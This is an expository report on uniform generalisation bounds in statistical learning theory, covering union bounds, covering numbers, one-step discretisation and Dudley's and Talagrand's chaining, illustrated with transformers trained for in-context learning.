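# Uniform generalisation bounds from covering numbers and sub-Gaussian increments, and their use in transformer theory

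## Why a generalisation bound must hold for all parameters at once

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data, with high probability over the random draw of the training set. These bounds are central to statistical learning theory. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the basic tools in 1969 and 1970, according to the history in Alquier (2021), *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*.

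The set-up needs only a few objects. There are n training samples z₁, …, zₙ, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. There is a set Θ of possible parameter settings, and a loss ℓ(θ; z) that measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the sample z. For an image classifier, z is a picture together with its correct label, and the loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Two averages of the loss matter, and so does the difference between them:

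- population risk: R(θ) = E ℓ(θ; z), the expected loss on a new sample;
- empirical risk: R̂(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; zᵢ), the average loss on the training samples;
- centred empirical average: X(θ) = R̂(θ) − R(θ).

We can compute R̂ from the data, but we can't compute R, the quantity that matters, because the distribution is unknown. Training usually means looking for a θ that makes R̂ small (empirical risk minimisation), in the hope that R is then small too. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on the size of X(θ). Each θ has its own X(θ), and all of them depend on the same n samples, so mathematicians treat the whole family as one random object, called an empirical process.

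### What goes wrong when the data choose the model

For a single θ, fixed before anyone looks at the data, there is little to worry about. X(θ) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and such averages are typically of size 1/√n. Hoeffding's inequality makes this precise. If the loss always lies between 0 and C, then with probability at least 1 − ξ

R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + C·√(log(1/ξ) / (2n)).

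The inequality requires θ to be fixed in advance, but training chooses θ̂ using the data. Alquier points out that the inequality does not apply to such a θ̂. The terms ℓ(θ̂; zᵢ) are no longer independent, because each depends on all the samples through θ̂.

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that every predictor has a population risk of ½. Suppose also that we fix a million predictors in advance, each a table of coin-flip guesses, and score them on n = 20 examples. Any particular predictor gets all 20 right with probability 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million, but the chance that at least one of the million does so is about 61 per cent. When one does, empirical risk minimisation will pick it because its training error is zero, even though its population risk is still ½. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each of the million predictors separately, but it does not apply to a predictor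 chosen using the same data.

(There is an easy practical remedy: keep some data back and score the chosen model on them. The held-out samples are independent of θ̂, so the single-model inequality applies again. This certifies one finished model. It does not tell anyone before training how many samples a given class of models needs, or how close the result will come to the best model in the class.)

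The theoretical remedy is to control X(θ) for every θ in Θ simultaneously. If |X(θ)| is small everywhere, then it is small at θ̂, however the data picked θ̂. Write sup|X(θ)| for the supremum of |X(θ)| over Θ, which one can read as its largest value. Let θ̂ minimise R̂ over Θ, and let θ₀ be any other point of Θ. Then

R(θ̂) = R̂(θ̂) − X(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ₀) − X(θ̂)

  = R(θ₀) + X(θ₀) − X(θ̂) ≤ R(θ₀) + 2·sup|X(θ)|.

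The first inequality holds because θ̂ has the smallest empirical risk. Since θ₀ was arbitrary, the trained model's risk minus the best risk in the class is at most 2·sup|X(θ)|. This difference is called the excess risk, and most theorems in this area bound a quantity of that form.

The factor 2 comes from bounding two terms, X(θ₀) and X(θ̂). Hoeffding's inequality is enough to bound X(θ₀), because θ₀ does not depend on the data. The difficulty is entirely in X(θ̂), because θ̂ is chosen using the data. Training also need not reach the exact minimum. If it stops at a θ̂ whose empirical risk is within η of the minimum, the same two lines give the bound with an extra η on the right.

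### The running example: a transformer that learns in context

The models of most interest here are transformers, the architecture behind current large language models. A transformer passes a sequence of vectors h₁, h₂, … (tokens) through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, which Bai, Chen and colleagues write as follows in *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023).

The attention part mixes information across tokens. It adds to each token hᵢ a weighted sum over all the tokens hⱼ in the sequence:

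hᵢ + Σ over heads of (1/length) · Σⱼ ReLU(⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩) · Vhⱼ.

Here Q, K and V are matrices of learned weights. One such triple is a head, and a layer usually has several. The inner product ⟨Qhᵢ, Khⱼ⟩ measures how relevant token j is to token i, and ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) sets negative scores to zero. Standard transformers use a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. Bai and colleagues use ReLU instead for technical convenience, and cite experiments in which ReLU transformers did as well as softmax ones on many language tasks.

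The second part is a small feed-forward network that acts on each token separately and replaces hᵢ by hᵢ + W₂·ReLU(W₁hᵢ), where W₁ and W₂ are two more weight matrices. The parameter θ consists of all the matrices in all the layers, and p is the total number of their entries.

In-context learning is such a model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input, with no change to θ. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on sequences of input–output pairs from randomly chosen functions, then tested them on new functions from the same class. On linear functions, the trained transformers performed close to the optimal least squares estimator. On sparse linear functions, two-layer neural networks and decision trees, they matched or beat learning algorithms designed for those classes.

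In the set-up of Bai and colleagues, each pretraining sequence starts with a task drawn from a distribution π. In linear regression, for example, a task is a hidden coefficient vector. The task generates N labelled examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and one further input, the query, whose label the transformer does not see. These form a sequence of N + 1 tokens, with a zero in place of the missing label. The transformer reads the sequence and predicts the query's label, and the loss is half the squared error of the prediction. Repeating this procedure n times, with a new task drawn each time, gives the pretraining set.

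So one sample z is an entire sequence together with the answer to its query, and this settles what n and N count. Take n = 10,000 sequences with N = 40 examples in each (40 is the context length that Bai and colleagues use in their linear regression experiments). The training set then contains 400,000 labelled examples in contexts, but X(θ) is an average of 10,000 terms. The 40 examples in one sequence share a hidden task, so they are independent of one another only once the task is fixed, whereas whole sequences are independent outright. Someone who counted every example as a sample would understate the error by a factor of about √40, or roughly six. (Sequences whose tokens depend on one another in more complicated ways, as in text or time series, need separate treatment.)

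A larger N lowers the best achievable population risk, because the model has more evidence about the task. Only a larger n brings the empirical risk closer to the population risk. The population risk is an average over tasks drawn from π, so it can be small even if the model performs poorly on a rare task, and a small value doesn't guarantee good performance on tasks from another distribution.

Papers use different symbols for these quantities, and the same letter can have different meanings within one paper. In the main text of Bai and colleagues' paper, N is the number of examples in a context and D is the dimension of a token. In the appendix proposition behind their generalisation bound, N is the number of training samples and D is the diameter of the parameter set. That proposition also uses δ for a covering radius in its assumptions and for a failure probability in its conclusion. This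 report uses n throughout for the number of independent training samples, N for the number of examples inside one context, p for the number of parameters, Δ for the diameter of the parameter set Θ, and ξ for the probability that a bound fails.

### Sub-Gaussian losses

Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded loss. The theory that follows works under a weaker condition, which is also more convenient when one has to control differences between losses. A random variable Y is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if

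E exp(Y²/σ²) ≤ 2.

The smallest σ for which this holds is the ψ₂ norm of Y, also known as its Orlicz or sub-Gaussian norm. The condition makes large values of |Y| rare, because by Markov's inequality the probability that |Y| ≥ t is at most E exp(Y²/σ²) / exp(t²/σ²), which is at most 2·exp(−t²/σ²). This bound decays like a Gaussian tail, hence the name "sub-Gaussian". Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, proves the converse, that a variable with such a tail satisfies the exponential condition up to a constant factor in σ. Replacing the 2 in the definition with any other constant above 1 would give an equivalent norm.

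Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian. If |Y| ≤ B, then E exp(Y²/σ²) ≤ exp(B²/σ²), which is at most 2 when σ ≥ B/√(log 2), about 1.2·B. The survey *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference* (2020) gives the same example. Gaussian variables are also sub-Gaussian, and a standard one has ψ₂ norm √(8/3), about 1.63. Exponential variables and squares of Gaussians are not sub-Gaussian. The squares matter for regression, because squared error with Gaussian noise is the square of a Gaussian. Bai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming labels of size at most B and clipping the model's predictions to the same range, so that the loss never exceeds 2B².

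From here on, b₀ denotes a sub-Gaussian scale that works for the loss ℓ(θ; z) at every fixed θ. The argument needs a tail bound for X(θ), the average of n independent copies of the loss minus its mean, which we derive in three steps.

1. Subtracting the mean at most doubles the scale. Jensen's inequality gives E ℓ² ≤ b₀²·log 2, so the mean, as a constant random variable, has ψ₂ norm at most b₀. The triangle inequality then gives at most 2b₀ for the difference.
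2. For a variable Y with mean zero and scale σ, the exponential moment satisfies E exp(sY) ≤ exp(s²σ²·log 2 / 2) for every real s. The constant comes from Leskelä and Zhukov (2025), in *Sharp constants relating the sub-Gaussian norm and the sub-Gaussian parameter*, who prove that it is the best possible. A fair ±1 coin flip attains it.
3. Exponential moments of independent variables multiply. Applying this to the average of n copies, then Markov's inequality, then the best choice of s, one gets a tail of 2·exp(−nt² / (2·log 2·σ²)).

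With σ = 2b₀, the result is

P(|X(θ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−nt² / (8·log 2·b₀²)).

Most texts write an unspecified constant c in the exponent, which is enough to show the shape of the bound. The important factor in the exponent is n, which implies that X(θ) has fluctuations of order b₀/√n.

### Finitely many models

Suppose Θ contains only m parameter settings. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

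P(max |X(θ)| ≥ t) ≤ 2m·exp(−nt² / (8·log 2·b₀²)).

Set the right side equal to ξ and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − ξ, every one of the m models satisfies

|X(θ)| ≤ 2.4·b₀·√(log(2m/ξ) / n).

This bound is already uniform, and proving it took one extra line. The errors of the m models are not independent, because they are measured on the same data, but the union bound does not need independence. Because the Gaussian tail falls so fast, multiplying the failure probability by m affects the bound only through log m. Alquier attributes the log m term to having to learn which of the m predictors is the best, and notes that the bound is informative only while log m is small compared with n.

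The price is surprisingly low. For a loss of 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives sharper constants than the general sub-Gaussian route, and the union bound turns it into R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + √(log(m/ξ) / (2n)) for all m models at once. With n = 10,000 samples and ξ = 0.01, the last term comes to:

| Number of models m | Largest excess of true over training error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 percentage points |
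| 1,000 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 4.0 percentage points |

Choosing among a million models instead of committing to one in advance exactly doubles the margin. Comparing the chosen model with the best of the million requires the two-sided version of the bound and the factor 2 from earlier, which gives an excess risk of at most 6.2 percentage points. The general sub-Gaussian constants would make every such figure about four times as large, because they must also hold for unbounded losses.

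The logarithm in the union bound cannot be removed in general. Vershynin notes that the largest of m independent standard Gaussian variables is about √(2·log m) on average, so the union bound is nearly tight for models whose errors are nearly independent.

In principle, the finite bound also covers a neural network with p parameters, each stored in 32 bits, because the network has at most 2³²ᵖ settings, which gives log m ≈ 22p. But with p = 1,000 and the same 10,000 samples, the margin is 1.05, so the bound is vacuous, since an error rate can never exceed 1. The union bound is loose here because it adds a full tail probability for every setting. Two settings that differ only in the last bit of one weight have almost identical losses, so if X is small at one, it is small at the other. Tim van Erven's *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) also notes that the union bound is crude when many hypotheses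 have very similar losses, and that the proof fails for a continuous class, where m is infinite. Both problems can be solved by replacing the number of points in Θ with a covering number, which is the number of small balls needed to cover Θ, provided that the loss changes little within each ball.

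## Covering a parameter set with finitely many points

Covering the parameter set Θ requires a distance ρ(θ, θ′) between parameter settings, such as the Euclidean length of θ − θ′. An ε-covering of Θ, or ε-net, is a finite set of points in Θ such that every θ in Θ lies within ε of some point in the set. The covering number Cov(Θ, ε) is the size of the smallest ε-covering, and its logarithm is the metric entropy of Θ at scale ε. On a line, each point covers a stretch of length 2ε, so the interval from −r to r needs r/ε points, rounded up.

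In higher dimensions the smallest covering is hard to find, and it is easier to count points that keep their distance from one another. Call a set of points ε-separated if any two of them are more than ε apart. The packing number Pack(Θ, ε) is the size of the largest ε-separated set in Θ. Let T be such a largest set. If some θ in Θ were more than ε from every point of T, one could add θ to T and get a larger ε-separated set, which is impossible. So T is also an ε-covering, and

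Cov(Θ, ε) ≤ Pack(Θ, ε).

This step loses at most a factor of 2 in the radius, because a ball of radius ε cannot contain two points more than 2ε apart, and so Pack(Θ, 2ε) ≤ Cov(Θ, ε).

Packing numbers are also easier to bound when Θ has an awkward shape, because a subset never has a larger packing number than the set containing it. A subset can have a larger covering number, because the centres have to lie in the subset. In an example from Sutherland (2025), *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, the point 0 covers the interval from −ε to ε, but if 0 is removed from the interval, covering the rest takes two points.

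### Comparing volumes

In any p-dimensional normed space, a ball of radius r has an ε-covering with at most (1 + 2r/ε)ᵖ points.

To prove this, take a largest ε-separated set T in B and put a ball of radius ε/2 around each of its points. No two of these small balls overlap, because a shared point would put their centres within ε of each other. All of them lie inside the ball of radius r + ε/2 that has the same centre as B. A ball of radius s has volume c·sᵖ, where c depends on the norm but not on s or on where the ball is. The small balls together cannot have more volume than the large one, so

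|T|·c·(ε/2)ᵖ ≤ c·(r + ε/2)ᵖ.

Dividing by c·(ε/2)ᵖ gives |T| ≤ (1 + 2r/ε)ᵖ, and T is an ε-covering. The constant c cancels, so the bound is the same for every norm. This is convenient for neural networks, whose parameters are matrices with several natural norms.

Volume also gives a lower bound, which the lecture notes *Packing and Covering Numbers* derive alongside the upper one. The balls of radius ε around the points of a covering must have a total volume at least that of B, so every covering has at least (r/ε)ᵖ points. The number of points needed is therefore exponential in p. In an infinite-dimensional space, a ball cannot be covered by finitely many balls of small radius, and Sutherland notes that the approach cannot work there.

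For p = 10, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound is 21¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10¹³ points. Its natural logarithm is only about 30, compared with 222 when counting every 32-bit setting of ten parameters. The last column below gives the margin from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, for a loss between 0 and 1, n = 10,000 samples and ξ = 0.01. So far, this margin applies only at the points of the net.

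| Radius ε | Points needed, at most | Logarithm | Margin at the net points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 × 10⁶ | 16 | 0.032 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 30 | 0.042 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 53 | 0.054 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 × 10³³ | 76 | 0.063 |

Making the net 500 times finer only doubles the margin.

### The local covering condition

General theorems usually assume a covering bound of this form instead of assuming that Θ is a ball. In the proposition behind their generalisation bound, Bai and colleagues require a constant A such that every ball of radius r in Θ satisfies

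log Cov(ball, ε) ≤ p·log(2Ar/ε)  for all 0 < ε ≤ 2r.

A norm ball satisfies this with A = 2. When ε ≤ 2r, we have 1 ≤ 2r/ε, so 1 + 2r/ε ≤ 4r/ε = 2Ar/ε.

The same constant works for every bounded subset Θ of a p-dimensional normed space, however irregular. A ball in Θ is the part of a norm ball that lies in Θ. Its covering number is at most its packing number, which is at most the packing number of the whole norm ball. If two layers of a network share weights, the shared weights count once towards p, the dimension of the space containing Θ.

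The condition is local because it applies to small balls as well as to Θ as a whole. It sets the same upper limit on the number of points needed to cover a ball of radius 0.001 at ε = 0.0001 as a ball of radius 1 at ε = 0.1. The bound that follows needs only a covering of the whole set, but chaining also needs coverings of small pieces.

### A uniform bound from a single net

The simplest way to pass from a net to all of Θ is one-step discretisation. It needs two assumptions, which must hold for every possible sample z:

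- |ℓ(θ; z)| ≤ b₀ for every θ;
- |ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ′; z)| ≤ b₁·ρ(θ, θ′) for every pair θ, θ′.

The second assumption makes the loss b₁-Lipschitz in θ. Here b₀ and b₁ are hard limits, which is a stronger requirement than a sub-Gaussian scale. To keep the formulas short, let Θ be a norm ball of diameter Δ = 2r, so that it has an ε-covering of at most (1 + Δ/ε)ᵖ points. (For a general set of diameter Δ, replace Δ by 2Δ inside the logarithms.)

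At the net points the problem is finite. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that, with probability at least 1 − ξ, every net point θ′ satisfies

|X(θ′)| ≤ b₀·√(2·[p·log(1 + Δ/ε) + log(2/ξ)] / n).

Any other θ has a net point θ′ within distance ε. Moving from θ′ to θ changes the empirical risk by at most b₁ε, and it changes the population risk by at most b₁ε too. So X changes by at most 2b₁ε, and on the same event

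sup|X(θ)| ≤ b₀·√(2·[p·log(1 + Δ/ε) + log(2/ξ)] / n) + 2b₁ε.

It remains to choose ε. A finer net reduces the last term but has more points. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, states a bound of this kind with an infimum over the radius. One may take the infimum because these coverings don't depend on the data, so the best radius can be fixed in advance. The minimum has no convenient formula, but a rough choice is good enough. The first term is of order b₀/√n or larger whatever ε is, so there is no point in making 2b₁ε much smaller than that. With ε = b₀/(b₁√n), the last term is 2b₀/√n, and

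sup|X(θ)| ≤ (b₀/√n)·(2 + √(2p·log(1 + b₁Δ√n/b₀) + 2·log(2/ξ))).

Up to a constant factor this is

b₀·√([p·log(1 + b₁Δ√n/b₀) + log(1/ξ)] / n).

The bound depends on the distance ρ only through the product b₁Δ, which limits how much the loss can change across Θ. Rescaling ρ multiplies Δ and divides b₁ by the same factor, so the bound stays the same. For the same reason, the covering and the Lipschitz constant must use the same distance.

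In the earlier example, 1,000 parameters stored in 32 bits each gave a vacuous margin of 1.05 with 10,000 samples. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and b₁Δ = 10, Hoeffding's inequality for that range, with ε = 1/(b₁√n), gives a margin of 0.61. Optimising ε numerically lowers it only to 0.60. This guarantee is still poor, but it is no longer vacuous, and it holds for real-valued parameters of any precision.

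Sutherland works through a case where all the constants are explicit, logistic regression. The model scores an input x by the inner product w·x, the label y is 1 or −1, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−y·(w·x))). Let the weight vector have length at most W and the input length at most C. The slope of the loss as a function of the score never exceeds 1 in size, so the loss is C-Lipschitz in w. Its values lie in an interval of length WC. With a net of radius W/√(8n), the result is that with probability at least 1 − ξ every w satisfies

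R(w) ≤ R̂(w) + (WC/√(2n))·(1 + √(log(1/ξ) + (p/2)·log(72n))).

For p = 10, n = 10,000, ξ = 0.01 and W = C = 1, the margin is 0.067. For a single weight vector fixed in advance it would be 0.015, so making the bound hold uniformly over a continuum of models increases the margin by a factor of about 4.4. The net used to derive the uniform bound has up to 2 × 10²⁹ points. W does not appear inside the logarithm because the range of the loss and its largest change across Θ are both proportional to W, so their ratio does not depend on W.

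### The extra ½·log n

The price of using a single net is the √n inside the logarithm. When n is large,

log(1 + b₁Δ√n/b₀) ≈ log(b₁Δ/b₀) + ½·log n,

so the bracket contains an extra p·½·log n. For b₁Δ/b₀ = 10 and n = 10,000, the two terms on the right are 2.3 and 4.6, so two thirds of the complexity term comes from the fineness of the net. The rate suffers slightly as well. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 samples should reduce an error of order 1/√n by a factor of 10, but here the part that depends on p falls by a factor of only 8.7.

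A coarser net recovers some of this. With ε = (b₀/b₁)·√(p/n), moving off the net adds 2b₀·√(p/n) to the bound, which is no larger in order than the rest, and the extra term becomes ½·log(n/p). This is a real improvement when n is only a modest multiple of p, but the logarithm still grows without limit if p stays fixed while n grows. Sutherland points out that the logarithmic factor is unnecessary and that chaining removes it.

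The extra log n factor matters only if the result is stated precisely enough to show logarithmic factors. In *Transformers as Bayesian In-Context Experimenters*, Li and Simchi-Levi (2026) apply one-step discretisation to transformers trained to imitate a Bayesian procedure for running a two-arm experiment, which updates the probability of treatment as outcomes arrive. Each assignment depends on earlier outcomes, so one sample is a whole trajectory, as with pretraining sequences. They clip the labels, outputs and hidden states, which gives the loss a hard bound and a finite Lipschitz constant L. They then set ε to the loss bound divided by L√n, where n is the number of trajectories, and obtain an error of order √([Õ(p) + log(1/ξ)] / n). The Õ hides logarithmic factors, including ½·log n and log L, so chaining would not have improved the theorem as stated.

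### Where one step is not enough

The more serious limitation is the assumption that the loss is Lipschitz for every sample. Sutherland's argument relaxes this a little by letting each sample have its own Lipschitz constant. The error from replacing a parameter with its nearest net point then depends on the average of these constants, so a few large ones have little effect. But each sample's constant must still hold for all pairs θ, θ′.

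The sub-Gaussian increment condition requires only that, for each fixed pair θ and θ′, the difference ℓ(θ; z) − ℓ(θ′; z) is sub-Gaussian with scale at most b₁·ρ(θ, θ′). For a fixed pair at distance ε, the difference X(θ) − X(θ′) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so its typical size is b₁ε/√n, far below the worst case of 2b₁ε. However, a ball around a net point contains infinitely many θ, and the bound has to hold for all of them simultaneously.

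A linear loss shows how much the worst case can exceed the typical case. Let z be a vector of p independent standard Gaussians and let ℓ(θ; z) = ⟨θ, z⟩. The population risk is zero everywhere, and X(θ) = ⟨θ, z̄⟩, where z̄ is the average of the n samples. For a fixed θ at Euclidean distance ε from θ′, the difference X(θ) − X(θ′) is Gaussian with standard deviation ε/√n. The largest difference over the ball of radius ε around θ′ is ε times the length of z̄, which is about ε·√(p/n). With p = 10,000, this is about 100 times the standard deviation for a fixed θ. The θ that attains the largest difference lies in the direction of z̄ from θ′, so it depends on the data.

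In this example one can calculate the supremum directly. In general, bounding X inside a small ball is the original problem on a smaller scale, and a second, finer net leaves smaller balls with the same difficulty. But the increments shrink with the balls, so one can keep refining the net and add up the changes from each level to the next.

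## How chaining bounds a supremum

Chaining connects every parameter in Θ to one fixed parameter through a sequence of nets, each with half the radius of the one before, and adds up the changes in X at each step. It requires controlling the differences X(θ) − X(θ′) rather than X itself.

Let every X(θ) have mean zero. The process X has sub-Gaussian increments for a distance d if every pair θ, θ′ and every real s satisfy

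E exp(s·[X(θ) − X(θ′)]) ≤ exp(s²·d(θ, θ′)²/2).

*Sub-Gaussian Processes and Chaining* (Duchi, 2021) uses this definition. The simplest example is a Gaussian process, whose increments are all Gaussian. The condition then holds with equality if d is the standard deviation of the increment.

### The increments of an empirical average

The increment condition on the loss, with scale b₁·ρ(θ, θ′), concerns a single sample. To see what it implies for the average over n samples, repeat the argument that gave the tail of X(θ), with the difference of two losses in place of one loss. Subtracting the mean at most doubles the scale, to 2b₁ρ, and averaging n independent copies divides the exponent of the exponential moment by n. So X has sub-Gaussian increments for the distance a·ρ(θ, θ′), where

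a = 2√(log 2)·b₁/√n ≈ 1.67·b₁/√n.

If the loss is b₁-Lipschitz for every sample, Hoeffding's lemma gives the slightly better a = b₁/√n.

### Links between nets

Chaining needs one fact about finite maxima. Suppose Y₁, …, Yₘ each satisfy E exp(sY) ≤ exp(s²σ²/2) for every s. They need not be independent. For s > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(s·E max Yᵢ) ≤ E exp(s·max Yᵢ) ≤ Σ E exp(s·Yᵢ) ≤ m·exp(s²σ²/2).

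Taking logarithms and choosing s = √(2·log m)/σ gives E max Yᵢ ≤ σ·√(2·log m).

For k = 0, 1, 2, …, let Tₖ be a smallest covering of Θ with radius Δ/2ᵏ, and let Nₖ be the number of points in it. At k = 0 a single point θ₀ is enough, because all of Θ lies within Δ of it. For each point of Tₖ, choose the nearest point of Tₖ₋₁ as its parent, which is at most Δ/2ᵏ⁻¹ away.

Start from any point θ of a fine net T_K and follow the parents back to θ₀. This gives a chain θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_K = θ with one point from each net, and the increments along it telescope:

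X(θ) − X(θ₀) = Σ [X(θₖ) − X(θₖ₋₁)], summed over k = 1, …, K.

Each point of Tₖ has only one parent, so there are only Nₖ different links between Tₖ and Tₖ₋₁, however many chains pass through them. The fact about finite maxima, with σ = aΔ/2ᵏ⁻¹, shows that the largest of these Nₖ links is on average at most

2√2·a·(Δ/2ᵏ)·√(log Nₖ).

The largest sum is at most the sum of the largest terms. Adding up the levels gives

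E max [X(θ) − X(θ₀)] ≤ 2√2·a·Σ (Δ/2ᵏ)·√(log Nₖ),

where the maximum runs over T_K. If X is continuous in θ, every θ in Θ is a limit of net points, and letting K grow extends the bound to the supremum over all of Θ.

Duchi gets the same constant with the same argument. Van Handel (2016), in *Probability in High Dimension*, instead links the point nearest to θ itself in each net to the one in the next. At level k, the links can then be as long as 3Δ/2ᵏ and number up to Nₖ·Nₖ₋₁, so the constant 2√2 becomes 6.

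### Dudley's entropy integral

Textbooks usually write the sum as an integral. Between ε = Δ/2ᵏ⁺¹ and ε = Δ/2ᵏ, the function √(log Cov(Θ, ε)) is at least √(log Nₖ), and the interval has half the length Δ/2ᵏ. So

E sup [X(θ) − X(θ₀)] ≤ 4√2·a·∫ √(log Cov(Θ, ε)) dε, with ε running from 0 to Δ/2.

This is Dudley's entropy integral. Replacing the sum with an integral weakens the bound by at most a constant factor, and van Handel describes the purpose of this step as purely aesthetic.

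Andrei Kolmogorov developed chaining in 1934 but apparently never published it, according to the historical notes in van Handel. Richard Dudley's 1967 paper on Gaussian processes made its connection with covering numbers widely known. Dudley credited Volker Strassen with the link between entropy and regularity, and later pointed out that V. N. Sudakov was the first to state and prove the theorem. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' obituary, *Richard (Dick) Dudley*, credits Dudley, Sudakov, Xavier Fernique and Strassen with changing the field in the late 1960s.

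For a parameter set of dimension p, the local covering condition is enough to evaluate the integral. Θ lies in a ball of radius Δ around any of its points, so log Cov(Θ, ε) ≤ p·log(2AΔ/ε). Substituting ε = uΔ and extending the range to u = 1, one finds that the integral is at most

Δ·√p·∫ √(log(2A/u)) du ≤ Δ·√p·√(1 + log(2A)).

The inequality is Jensen's, since the average of log(1/u) over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly 1. With a ≈ 1.67·b₁/√n, the result is

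E sup [X(θ) − X(θ₀)] ≤ C·b₁Δ·√(p/n),

where C depends only on A. The ½·log n of the single-net bound has gone. Going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 samples now reduces the bound by a factor of exactly 10.

The logarithm disappears because the fine levels cost so little. For a norm ball in p = 10 dimensions, (1 + 2ᵏ)¹⁰ points are enough at level k, and the levels contribute as follows:

| Level k | Longest link | Number of links, at most | Contribution, in units of aΔ |
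|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Δ | 5.9 × 10⁴ | 4.7 |
| 2 | Δ/2 | 9.8 × 10⁶ | 2.8 |
| 3 | Δ/4 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.7 |
| 4 | Δ/8 | 2.0 × 10¹² | 0.9 |
| 5 | Δ/16 | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.5 |
| 10 | Δ/512 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.02 |
| All levels | | | 11.3 |

The length of the links halves at each level, while the square root of the logarithm of their number grows slowly, so more than 80 per cent of the sum comes from the first three levels. With a single net, the remainder below the net's radius needs a worst-case bound, and the radius has to shrink as n grows. With chaining, the sum stays finite even if the net is refined forever.

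For a norm ball in any dimension, the sum is about 3.6·aΔ·√p. This can be checked against the earlier example of a linear loss with standard Gaussian z, where a = 1/√n exactly and the supremum over a Euclidean ball of diameter Δ is about 0.5·Δ·√(p/n). The chaining bound is 3.6·Δ·√(p/n), which is about seven times too large but has the correct dependence on Δ, p and n. The single-net argument does not apply to this loss, because no Lipschitz constant works for every z.

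Duchi's slides include a version for losses with a different Lipschitz constant for each sample. The expected supremum is again of order Δ·√(p/n), multiplied by the root mean square of those constants, so the constants need only have a finite second moment. The course notes *Lecture 18* (2016) use Dudley's integral to get a similar improvement for classes of functions with finite VC dimension ν. For yes-or-no classifiers, ν is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The notes obtain an error of order √(ν/n), where an earlier argument in the course gave √(ν·log n/n).

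### Infinite dimension and generic chaining

In infinite dimensions, chaining can improve the rate of convergence. Van Handel studies the largest gap between a function's average over n samples and its expectation, over all 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1]. The metric entropy of this class is of order 1/ε. A single net of radius ε gives an error of order √(1/(εn)) + ε, which is at best of order n^(−1/3). Dudley's bound integrates the square root of the entropy, which is of order 1/√ε and has a finite integral near zero. The bound is therefore of order n^(−1/2), and no smaller order is possible.

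For functions of d variables, the entropy is of order ε^(−d), so Dudley's integral diverges when d ≥ 2. To avoid this, one can stop the chain at a small radius δ and use the worst-case Lipschitz bound below that radius. Van Handel obtains the correct rate, n^(−1/d), this way for d ≥ 3. For d = 2, the method gives n^(−1/2)·log n, but the true rate is n^(−1/2)·√(log n).

Michel Talagrand's generic chaining closes this gap. Dudley's argument pays at each level for the θ that is farthest from the net, even though a different θ may be the worst one at each level. Generic chaining fixes the number of points in advance, with at most 2^(2ᵏ) of them in Tₖ, and adds up the distances for each θ separately. Up to a constant factor, the two bounds are

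- Dudley: Σ 2^(k/2)·sup d(θ, Tₖ), with a separate supremum at each level;
- generic chaining: sup Σ 2^(k/2)·d(θ, Tₖ), with one supremum over θ of the whole sum.

The nets can be denser in some parts of Θ than in others, where needed. Talagrand proved in 1987 that for Gaussian processes, the best choice of nets gives a bound that matches the expected supremum up to a universal constant. Many readers found his original proof of this majorizing measure theorem opaque, and mathematicians are still looking for better ones. *A Bayesian Proof and Interpretation of Talagrand's Majorizing Measure Theorem* (2026) proves the lower bound on the expected supremum by a statistical argument that avoids the usual geometric constructions.

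For a ball in p dimensions, a cleverer choice of nets could improve only the constant in Dudley's bound. Sudakov proved that the expected supremum of a Gaussian process is at least a constant times ε·√(log Cov(Θ, ε)) for every ε, with distances measured by the standard deviation of the increments. Van Handel points out that this lower bound is the largest term of the series in Dudley's bound. If the terms shrink geometrically, the sum and the largest term have the same order. In the table above, the total of 11.3 is only 2.4 times the largest term.

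Dudley's integral can grow faster than the expected supremum when the index set is elongated. Take an ellipsoid with half-axes 1, 1/√2, 1/√3, …, 1/√p and the Gaussian process ⟨θ, g⟩, where θ ranges over the ellipsoid and g is a standard Gaussian vector. The expected supremum grows like √(log p), but Dudley's integral grows like log p. The two differ only by a factor of order √(log p), which is about 3.7 for a million parameters.

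### A bound that holds with high probability

So far the bounds concern the expected supremum, while a generalisation bound has to hold with probability at least 1 − ξ. The usual tool is a version of chaining in Orlicz norms. Write ψ(x) = exp(x²) − 1 for the function behind the ψ₂ norm. Its inverse is ψ⁻¹(y) = √(log(1 + y)). Suppose X has mean zero and the ψ₂ norm of X(θ) − X(θ′) is at most ρ(θ, θ′). Then for every t ≥ 0

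P(sup |X(θ) − X(θ′)| ≥ C·(J + t)) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/Δ²),

where the supremum runs over all pairs, and J is the integral of ψ⁻¹(Cov(Θ, ε)) from 0 to Δ. Green (2016), in *Lecture 20*, gives a proof that also covers the heavier tails exp(−x^q) with q between 1 and 2. Bai and colleagues take the theorem from Section 5.6 of Martin Wainwright's textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics*, with C = 8 and the tail 1/ψ(t/Δ), which is the same up to a factor of 2. (Their printed version has the inequality inside the probability the wrong way round.)

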